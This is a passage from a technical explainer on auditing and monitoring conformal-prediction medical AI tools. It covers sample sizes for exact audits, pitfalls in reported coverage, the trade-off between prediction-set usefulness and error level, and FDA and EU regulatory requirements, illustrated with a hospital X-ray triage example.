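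Hu and Su found the same trade-off. When they recalibrated the combined predictor on answers given under pressure, coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 options. The set contained a single answer for 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone with the original threshold. Recalibration corrects the error rate but does not make the model better at its task. If a new scanner has made the condition harder to see, the hospital may have to retrain the model on the new images and then recalibrate it on cases not used for retraining.

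The new threshold is valid only until the next change, so the hospital should treat a new scanner, an update to the imaging software or a new source of patients as a reason to recalibrate. It should not wait for a rise in missed patients, because with three misses permitted a year, even a doubled miss rate could take a long time to notice.

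## Auditing the finished system on new cases

To audit the finished tool, a hospital runs it on new patients, establishes who has the condition and counts the misses. The audit does not need the assumptions behind a calibration guarantee, chiefly that later patients resemble the calibration patients and that the software picks the right score. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) points out that this count gives an exact limit on the miss rate for any kind of prediction set, provided the audit cases are independent of every choice about the system. A hospital can therefore audit a reweighted threshold, or one extrapolated from a fitted curve, in the same way as an ordinary one.

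### Setting up the audit

The order of the steps matters, because a decision made after seeing the results can turn a failure into a pass.

1. Freeze the model, the threshold, the software version and the rule for what staff do with each set. A change to any of them means a new audit.
2. Write down which error counts. For the X-ray tool, it is a patient with the condition who gets {absent}. Empty sets lead to a prompt reading, so the hospital records them separately.
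3. Name the groups that must pass on their own, and fix the number of patients and of permitted misses for each.
4. Take new patients from the place of use as they arrive, with one X-ray each. Establish the diagnosis in the same way whatever the tool returned. If only patients with a suspicious result get a CT scan, the records will list many of the missed patients as healthy.
5. Count the misses and calculate an upper limit for the miss rate.

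Zwart recommends a similar sequence and stresses that the limits are exact only for a rate declared in advance at one fixed threshold. Until the audit ends, radiologists should read every X-ray within the hour, so that no patient depends on an untested tool.

Whether a system meets its coverage target can depend on how the cases are grouped. Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, sorted 3,434 people in a Canadian research network into Parkinson's disease, a mixed group of atypical and other neurological conditions, and healthy controls. One of their rules for forming prediction sets covered 90.7% of the healthy controls' records, against a target of 90%. Among the controls' records missing the most information, it covered only 81.0%, and those records accounted for 94 of the 115 misses.

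But each group needs its own audit patients. If the tool has to pass in every group, the hospital can audit each one at the same 5% risk of error, because a tool that breaks the limit in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing in that group.

### How many patients a pass requires

Suppose the audit includes m sick patients and the tool misses K of them. The exact upper limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the miss rate U at which K or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

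P(at most K misses in m patients, if the miss rate is U) = 0.05.

The tool passes if U is at most α. With no misses, the probability on the left is (1 − U)^m, so a pass requires

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05.

With no misses allowed, the audit needs as many cases as calibrating at the largest score with 95% confidence: 299 at α = 0.01 and 2,995 at α = 0.001, or roughly 3/α. If the hospital allows one miss, it needs about 4,740 cases at α = 0.001. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, derive the figure of 2,995 for detectors of AI-written text, where the error is a false alarm about a human author. They note that the upper confidence limit on the error rate does not give the probability that a particular system is safe. The 95% means that in at least 95% of audits, the limit is no lower than the true error rate.

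To pass the audit at α = 0.005, the X-ray tool has to be tested on 598 sick patients without a miss. Since 3% of patients are sick, the hospital has to include about 19,900 patients, which takes a year. Even a good tool may fail the audit, as the last two columns of the table show.

| Misses allowed | Sick patients needed | Time to collect them | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.25% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
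|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 12 months | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 19 months | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | About 1,260 | 25 months | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | About 2,100 | 3.5 years | 57% | 98% |

The chance of passing also depends on the size of the calibration set. If the threshold is the largest of n calibration scores, an audit of m patients finds no score above it only if the highest of all n + m scores belongs to a calibration patient. When all the patients are exchangeable, the chance of this is n/(n + m). With 199 calibration patients and 598 audit patients, the chance is 25%, so a hospital that calibrates on the minimum number of patients should expect to fail. With 598 patients in each set, the chance is 50%.

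A tool does not pass just because its observed miss rate is on target. Three misses among 598 patients is a rate of 0.5%, but the upper confidence limit is 1.29%. One to six misses would be inconclusive, while seven or more would show with 95% confidence that the tool exceeds the permitted rate. The prostate cancer detector that Olsson and colleagues ran at α = 0.001 missed one cancer out of 354, which gives an upper confidence limit of 1.3%, or 13 times the permitted rate.

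Mandap and colleagues warn that the limit assumes an audit size fixed in advance. A hospital breaks this assumption if it responds to a single miss by extending the audit to 947 patients, where one miss is allowed. If the true miss rate is exactly 0.5%, a hospital that would do this has a 7.6% chance of passing the tool, not 5%. If it would also continue to about 1,260 patients and allow two misses, the chance is 9.4%. The hospital can instead plan two looks from the start and allow a 2.5% chance of passing the tool at each. The first look then requires 736 sick patients without a miss.

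If the tool fails the audit and the hospital changes it, the hospital can add the patients from that audit to the calibration set, but it needs new patients for the next audit.

### Why the calibration cases cannot serve again

The 199 calibration patients can't count towards the 598, although including them would save four months. The threshold is the largest of their own scores, so even a useless model would miss none of them.

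Zwart explains the problem in general terms. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, exactly k calibration cases are at or below it. Because this number is known beforehand, the cases are not the independent trials that the binomial formula requires.

The formula happens to give a correct limit for the overall miss rate anyway. With no misses among 199 patients, the upper limit is 1.5%, the same as the 95% limit from the Beta law for a threshold at the largest of 199 scores. But this only restates the calibration guarantee, with all its assumptions. If a new scanner raised the scores of sick patients, there would still be no misses among the old calibration patients. For other rates, such as the share of wrong answers among one-answer sets, the formula can give a wrong number because these rates do not follow the Beta law.

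### Keeping unbounded sets from buying a pass

A set with every possible answer can never be a miss. If a share f of the sets are unbounded and the overall miss rate is q, the miss rate among the remaining sets is

q / (1 − f).

Mariya's exam questions show how large the difference can be. The table gives the results at a 95% target, using the models' uncorrected probabilities.

| Model and language | Coverage | Sets with every option | Miss rate among the other sets |
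|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 95.4% | 53% | 10% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 95.2% | 70% | 16% |
| Jais, English | 95.2% | 77% | 21% |
| Jais, Arabic | 95.2% | 77% | 21% |

All four combinations met the target, but when Jais excluded at least one option, it excluded the correct one in about a fifth of those cases.

In the Parkinson's study, the most cautious rule combined the sets from 21 analyses and never missed a patient in the atypical group. Among the records with the least information, this group had 43 to 45 patients in each of three repeats of the test. Bi and colleagues calculated that 43 patients without a miss support a coverage of only 93.3%. Their target was 95%, which would have required 59 patients without a miss. Pooling the three repeats would have given 132 records and raised the supported coverage to 97.8%, which would have appeared to meet the target, but it would have counted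 many people up to three times.

Bi and colleagues also tried the bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results. It gave a lower limit of 100%, because drawing from results that contain no misses can never produce one. The bootstrap is therefore useless when an audit finds no misses, which is the result auditors hope for at a small α.

Even with enough patients, passing the audit would have meant little, because 96.5% of the prediction sets for records with the least information contained all three diagnoses.

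The X-ray tool saves work only when it returns {absent}, so the hospital has to count how often the tool returns each type of set among all 19,900 audit patients, not just the 598 sick ones. The hospital can then test its second limit, that at most one in 1,000 {absent} results may be wrong.

This requires 2,995 {absent} results with no sick patients among them, by the zero-miss rule. If the tool returned {absent} for 40% of patients, the audit would contain almost 8,000 such results, and with no misses the upper limit would be 0.04%. If it returned {absent} for only 200 patients, the upper limit would be 1.5% even with no misses. A tool that returns both answers for nearly every patient would therefore pass the first test but fail the second.

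### Coverage figures that do not test the threshold

Many papers report coverage averaged over random splits of the data into calibration and test cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using at least 100 splits to find mistakes in the software. This average does not test any single threshold, because each split produces a different one.

It hardly tests the model either. The counting argument applies to any fixed pool of cases, so if no scores are equal, average coverage over all possible splits is exactly k/(n + 1). Correct software will produce this figure whether the model is excellent or useless, and even if the pool is full of wrong diagnoses. The arithmetic alone therefore explains Mariya's close match to the target over 100 splits. Running more splits adds no evidence about patients, because 100 splits that each test 200 of the same 400 sick patients produce 20,000 results from only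 400 people.

Other reports average over many levels of confidence. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.8%, which is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy over 15 ranges of confidence. This error describes the model's probabilities, not the coverage of its sets, and it is already larger than an α of 0.5%. The paper also defines risk as 1 minus coverage, which would make the curve of risk against coverage straight for any model, so its nearly straight curve does not support its claim of stable performance.

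Averaging coverage itself over many error levels is no better, because the average can hide a serious failure at a very small error level. The scanner fault that hides the condition in 2% of sick patients raises the miss rate at α = 0.005 to about five times the limit, yet coverage averages only one percentage point below target over the 99 error levels from 1% to 99%.

If coverage is allowed to fall ε below its target of 1 − α, the error rate can reach 1 + ε/α times α. If Mariya's margin of 0.006 were used as this tolerance, the error rate could reach 1.06 times α at α = 0.1, 2.2 times at α = 0.005 and 7 times at α = 0.001.

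Some methods make the tolerance explicit. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) lets users relax the coverage requirement by a tolerance they fix in advance. This is reasonable if the tolerance is a small fraction of α. With α = 0.005 and a tolerance of 0.001, the hospital would in effect test a limit of 0.6%, and the audit would need 498 sick patients instead of 598.

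### Small shortfalls in a white blood cell study

Mehmood and colleagues trained three neural networks to sort images of single blood cells into nine types, including the immature cells found in leukaemia, and averaged their outputs. They calibrated the combined model on 1,282 images and tested it on 3,205 others. Coverage was slightly below target at all three levels, as they acknowledge.

Chance affects such a result through both the calibration images and the test images. By the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give, the standard deviation of measured coverage with n calibration cases and m test cases is approximately

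√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)).

The table applies this to the study as if all the images were independent.

| Target coverage | Reported coverage | Standard deviation, percentage points | Chance of coverage this low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.2% | 0.7 | 13% |
| 90% | 89.7% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 1.3 | 39% |

The shortfalls are therefore not evidence of a mistake in the method, since a correct procedure gives coverage below its target almost half the time. Someone who accounted only for random variation in the test images would calculate the probability of the first result as about 2% and might look for a fault that does not exist.

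The test had about 186 misses in 3,205 images, or 5.8%, while the 95% target allows 5%. If the images are independent, the 90% Clopper–Pearson interval for the miss rate runs from 5.1% to 6.5%. In that case this threshold is very probably too low, even though Mehmood and colleagues set it correctly.

But the images are not independent. The calibration images came from about six patients and the test images from 16, or roughly 200 images per patient. Mehmood and colleagues warn, when discussing another measure, that treating the test images as independent would overstate precision.

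If misses within a patient have a correlation of only 0.05, 200 images of one patient's cells carry about as much information as 18 independent images. The calibration set is then equivalent to about 110 independent images and the test set to about 290. The standard deviation of coverage at the 95% target rises from 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points, so coverage of 92% would not have been surprising either. The real correlation may be higher or lower, but the study has too few patients to show whether its threshold is good or bad.

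Here too, the error rate depends on which errors are counted. No set in this test contained more than one cell type, and the model's top answer was right for about 99% of images. Wrong single answers can therefore account for only about one percentage point of the 5.8% of sets that missed the true cell type. The rest must be empty sets, which Mehmood and colleagues would send to a pathologist. A laboratory concerned about wrong answers would count about 1% errors, while one concerned about workload would count the empty sets.

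Mehmood and colleagues also recalibrated on 1,000 images from another collection and tested on 1,000 more. At all three levels, the reported coverage equals the share of sets that were not empty: 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4%. If these figures are correct, every non-empty set contained the true label, although the model misclassified 6% of the images in that collection. This is possible if every misclassified image got either an empty set or one with several labels. Or the calculation may have counted non-empty sets instead of correct ones. An audit table like Zwart's, which lists each type of set against the true label, would show which explanation is right.

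For a rule about patients, the sample in the first test is its 16 people, no matter how many cells each person supplied. Even if the model had missed no cells, the upper limit on the share of patients with a missed cell would be 17%.

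## Deciding whether the system is fit for use

A hospital can learn from an audit how often its tool misses patients, but it also has to decide whether the tool is worth using. As α shrinks, prediction sets grow and more cases go to a person. Two medical studies measured this effect, but at error levels far larger than the hospital's 0.005.

### Intervals too wide to guide a dose

In *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues predict how doctors should change the medication of hospital patients with Parkinson's disease. Too little medication leaves patients with disabling movement symptoms, and too much can cause involuntary movements. A classifier predicts whether a patient's dose needs to change, and another model predicts the percentage change.

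The study used records of 631 patients. The table shows the results of standard split conformal prediction, which gives every patient an interval of the same length. The last column shows the resulting interval for a predicted increase of 20%.

| Error level α | Coverage | Interval length, percentage points | Interval for a predicted increase of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 6.0 | +17% to +23% |
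| 0.2 | 84.0% | 11.2 | +14% to +26% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 25.8 | +7% to +33% |
| 0.05 | 97.7% | 49.2 | −5% to +45% |

Diaz-Rincon and colleagues chose α = 0.2 because the intervals at α = 0.05 were too wide for precise dosing. At 0.05, a doctor cannot tell from the interval whether to raise or lower the dose. Starting from α = 0.2, each halving of α roughly doubled the interval's length. If that pattern continued down to α = 0.005, the interval would extend more than 200 percentage points on either side of the prediction.

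Setting α = 0.2 makes the intervals short enough to use, but it allows one in five to miss the right dose change, and the study does not examine whether patients could tolerate that. The main test also included only patients whose dose actually changed, which a doctor would not know beforehand. When the classifier selected the patients, the standard method's intervals at α = 0.2 were 66 points long, which is longer than the intervals that had been considered too long at α = 0.05.

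The study's own method, CASCADE, shortens the interval when the classifier is confident and lengthens it when the classifier is uncertain. For the third of patients with the most confident classifications, the intervals were 39% shorter than the standard ones but covered only 69.7% of the true changes. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues accept this in exchange for 91.7% coverage in the least confident third. However, a doctor is most likely to act without further checks when the interval is short, and these short intervals were wrong 1.5 times as often as α permits. The overall coverage of 80.1% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have tuned the method on the same results that they report.

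### Extractions that a person still has to check

In other systems, a small α leaves more work for people. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used two 2025 language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, to extract findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports. An extraction counted as correct if it exactly matched a physician's annotation. The system accepts extractions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Here α limits the share of accepted extractions that are wrong, much like the hospital's limit on wrong {absent} results.

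| Error level α | GPT-4.1: sent to a person | GPT-4.1: accepted but wrong | Llama: sent to a person | Llama: accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| 0.10 | 59.3% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| 0.15 | 41.7% | 15.1% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 0.20 | 6.8% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 15.1% |

(The "accepted but wrong" columns give shares of the accepted extractions.)

The two models were about equally good at the task, but at α = 0.10 GPT-4.1 left three times as much work. Its wrong extractions often had very high confidence, so the threshold had to exclude many correct ones too. At α = 0.05 neither model saved any work. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the workload would still depend on how well their confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

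Both models also exceeded the 10% limit. Shrestha and Kim say their method has a finite-sample guarantee, but their formula contains no correction for a small sample. They choose the most lenient threshold that keeps the error rate in the calibration data at or below α, which favours thresholds that pass by luck. They also split individual extractions at random, so extractions from one report could be in both the calibration and the test data. Errors on entirely new reports could vary more.

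The same study extracted information from 1,000 drug labels, and another language model judged the results. About 2.3% of the extractions were wrong. The system accepted everything at α = 0.03 and nothing at α = 0.01, because no confidence threshold reduced the errors to 1%. A buyer would not learn this from a developer who quotes results only at α = 0.05. The buyer also could not tell from the overall error rate that 26% of the extractions about use in children were wrong, since these made up less than 2% of the total.

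### What a convenient α costs

If a developer chooses α to get sets of a convenient size, α no longer reflects how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the X-ray tool returned {absent} often enough to be useful only at α = 0.05. Adopting that level would raise the permitted misses from three a year to 30, although the disease had not changed. Trying several levels on the calibration data and keeping the most attractive one also weakens the guarantee, for the same reason that trying several models does.

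The hospital should instead set α according to the harm an error would cause, and treat unusable prediction sets as evidence that the tool cannot do the job. It can then look for a better model, give the tool a smaller role, or sometimes define the error more sensibly. A dose one percentage point outside its interval is probably harmless, so a limit on large dosing errors may allow shorter intervals than a limit on all misses.

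### Three possible decisions

A hospital can use a tool at the required error level, use it at a weaker level with human review, or not use it. The table shows the evidence for each decision. The last column is for the X-ray tool, with its present 120 sick patients and the 600 more that the hospital finds each year.

| Decision | Evidence needed | X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Use at the certified level | Enough independent calibration cases for the one threshold in use; an audit on new cases with an upper limit no higher than α; enough informative sets; a monitoring plan | Not yet: 0.5% needs 598 sick patients for calibration and another 598 for an audit without a miss |
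| Use at a weaker level with human review | The same evidence at the weaker level; a measured rate at which review catches the tool's misses before harm | Possible at 2.5%, if review prevents harm in four of every five misses |
| No use | Any one of these: unbounded sets for nearly everyone, a failed audit, a change in patients or equipment that nobody has tested, or no reliable way to establish the true answer | Applies now to sending {absent} X-rays to the back of the queue |

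With its 120 sick patients, the tool can return only unbounded sets at α = 0.005. If the threshold were set at the largest score instead, the tool would miss five sick patients a year on average, and the hospital could be 95% confident only that the tool would miss at most 2.5% of sick patients, or 15 a year.

The hospital therefore must not use the tool to delay readings by days. It can run the tool in the background while radiologists read every X-ray within the hour. Collecting the 478 calibration patients still needed would take about ten months, and the audit would take another 12. Even then, the tool would have only about a 50% chance of passing. It would also have to meet the separate limit of one wrong result per 1,000 {absent} results.

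The weaker level, 2.5%, might allow some use sooner, for example if the tool only changed the order of the queue and radiologists read every {absent} X-ray by the end of the same day without seeing the tool's answer. An audit at this level needs 119 new sick patients without a miss, which takes less than three months. The hospital would also have to show that at most three of the 15 possible misses a year led to harm.

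The hospital needs 14 misses in a row without harm to show with 95% confidence that review prevents harm in at least 80% of misses. At an average of five misses a year, that would take almost three years. The hospital could run a faster test by mixing old X-rays in which the tool had missed the condition into the daily reading lists and counting how many the radiologists caught. Doctors would still have to judge whether a delay of several hours was safe. This arrangement is unsuitable at any α if the condition can kill within an hour.

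### Monitoring after approval

After approval, the hospital has to notice if the miss rate rises. Misses at very small error levels are so rare that noticing a rise takes a long time.

Suppose a tool has a permitted miss rate of 0.001, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.002, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. This takes about 10,000 labelled outcomes. The permitted rate gives ten misses on average and the doubled rate gives 20. If the hospital raises the alarm at 16 misses or more, the chance of a false alarm is 4.9% and the chance of detecting the doubling is 84%. (The exact minimum for 80% is nearer 9,100 outcomes.)

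At α = 0.1, fewer than 100 outcomes are enough to detect a doubling of the error rate. For the X-ray tool at α = 0.005, the hospital needs outcomes from about 1,800 sick patients, which would take three years to collect. By then the tool would have missed about 18 patients instead of nine. Detecting a fivefold rise, like the one caused by the scanner fault that hid the condition in 2% of sick patients, would take about 220 sick patients, or more than four months.

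These figures apply to one test at a planned time. If the hospital ran a separate test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Outcomes also arrive late, because the hospital may discover a missed patient only when that patient returns.

Early warning therefore has to come from other signals:

- **The mix of sets.** If the tool normally returns {absent} for 40% of patients, it does so about 154 times a week. A fall to 30% would mean about 115 and would stand out within a week.
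- **The inputs.** The hospital can track scanner models, image brightness, patients' ages and the share of portable X-rays without knowing any diagnoses.
- **The scores of patients with a confirmed diagnosis.** About 10% of sick patients should score above the level that 10% of the calibration patients exceeded. If that share doubles, the hospital has a good chance of noticing within two months.

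None of these signals measures the miss rate. The scanner fault would add about 12 wrong {absent} results a year to roughly 8,000, too few for anyone to notice in the weekly counts. Rereading a sample would not help much either. If radiologists promptly reread a random tenth of the {absent} X-rays, they would find an average of 0.3 misses a year at the permitted rate and 0.6 at twice that rate.

A known change, such as new equipment, should therefore itself trigger recalibration. As a fallback, the tool should return {present, absent} for every patient after an alarm until someone has explained it.

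### What regulators ask for

As of late 2026, the general device rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union do not prescribe a coverage level, so manufacturers have to justify their own.

The FDA's main document on AI devices is still a draft. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should design, deploy and maintain a device. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

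The FDA has already finalized separate guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer can describe certain changes in advance and then make them without a new application for each. Recalibration seems well suited to such a plan because it changes only the threshold, not the model. The plan could specify the minimum number of local cases, the formula and the audit that each new threshold must pass.

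The FDA is also considering rules for generative AI, which would matter for tools that write X-ray reports. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) requested comments on how to assess the risk of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from a business lobby, supports the proposal to judge devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Both matter when choosing α. For example, a tool that delays a reading by days needs a smaller α than one that only suggests an order for the same day's work.

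Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but that regulators have no central system for tracking how these devices perform in use. A new FDA contract is meant to fill this gap. For now, a hospital cannot assume that a regulator will notice a rising miss rate.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers medical software. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) says the law has strengthened clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale, but considers certification too complex and expensive, especially for software. Lawmakers are revising the regulation, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the changes in December.

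*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't specify a number. The instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the high-risk rules cover AI-enabled medical devices.

These rules do not yet apply to such devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for regulated products. By October, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

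The requirement could also change before then. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a proposal to move medical devices into a different part of the Act to reduce the burden on manufacturers. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned against removing these devices from the Act's direct rules.

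A declared accuracy figure can be true but misleading. For example, a manufacturer could state 99.5% coverage for a tool that misses one in six patients with the dangerous condition. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* is more helpful for a buyer because it covers whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether an alert reaches people when performance drops. Kladny and colleagues also cite FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for healthcare AI that calls for calibrated uncertainty, but it is not law.

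### How much trust the guarantee deserves

Conformal prediction has a clear advantage over raw confidence scores. In the extraction study, GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on drug labels and overconfident on X-ray reports. On the labels, the system could accept every extraction, even at a confidence of 0.38, with only 2.3% wrong. For body parts in the X-ray reports, the threshold had to be above 0.999 to reduce the error rate in the calibration data to 10%. A rule such as "accept anything above 0.95" would have been too strict for the labels and too lenient for the X-ray reports.

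A simpler correction based on labelled cases might also have helped, and Shrestha and Kim did not test one. But correct conformal software has another advantage at very small error levels because it returns an unbounded set when the data cannot support the requested α. A raw confidence of 0.995, by contrast, looks the same whether the developer checked it on 120 patients or 12,000.

Kladny and colleagues object that a formal guarantee can make people trust a system more than they should. They argue that because the average guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, inexperienced clinicians may think the size does not matter. They warn that this false sense of safety could contribute to wrong diagnoses, and that repeated failures could damage trust in medical AI more widely. The extraction study supports their concern, since both models exceeded the limit it describes as guaranteed.

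The objection is stronger at smaller α, because a doubled error rate takes longer to discover and a hospital could wrongly trust the system for years. Conformal prediction is still a better way to set a threshold than guessing from raw scores, but the hospital should trust the resulting system only as far as an audit on its own patients supports.

### What a developer should disclose

Kladny and colleagues call for reporting standards that explain what users can and cannot expect from a conformal predictor. For a very small error level, a developer should disclose:

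- which error α limits, which patients it applies to, and what estimate of harm led to that value
- when the developer fixed α, and which other error levels, models and settings it tried
- how many independent patients it used for calibration, where and when they came from, and how doctors established their diagnoses
- the threshold, its rank among the calibration scores, the software version, and whether the guarantee is an average or applies to this threshold with a stated confidence
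- the number of audit patients and misses, with an upper limit for the miss rate, for each hospital and each group that needs its own guarantee
- a count of every type of prediction set against the true diagnosis, including unbounded and empty sets
- which changes require a new calibration, who monitors the tool, and what happens after an alarm.

An honest summary for the X-ray tool with its threshold at the largest calibration score would currently read: "We calibrated this tool on 120 patients with the condition at one hospital. If future patients resemble them, we are 95% confident that it will wrongly return {absent} for at most 2.5% of patients with the condition. Our data do not support a limit of 0.5%, and we have not yet audited the tool on new patients."
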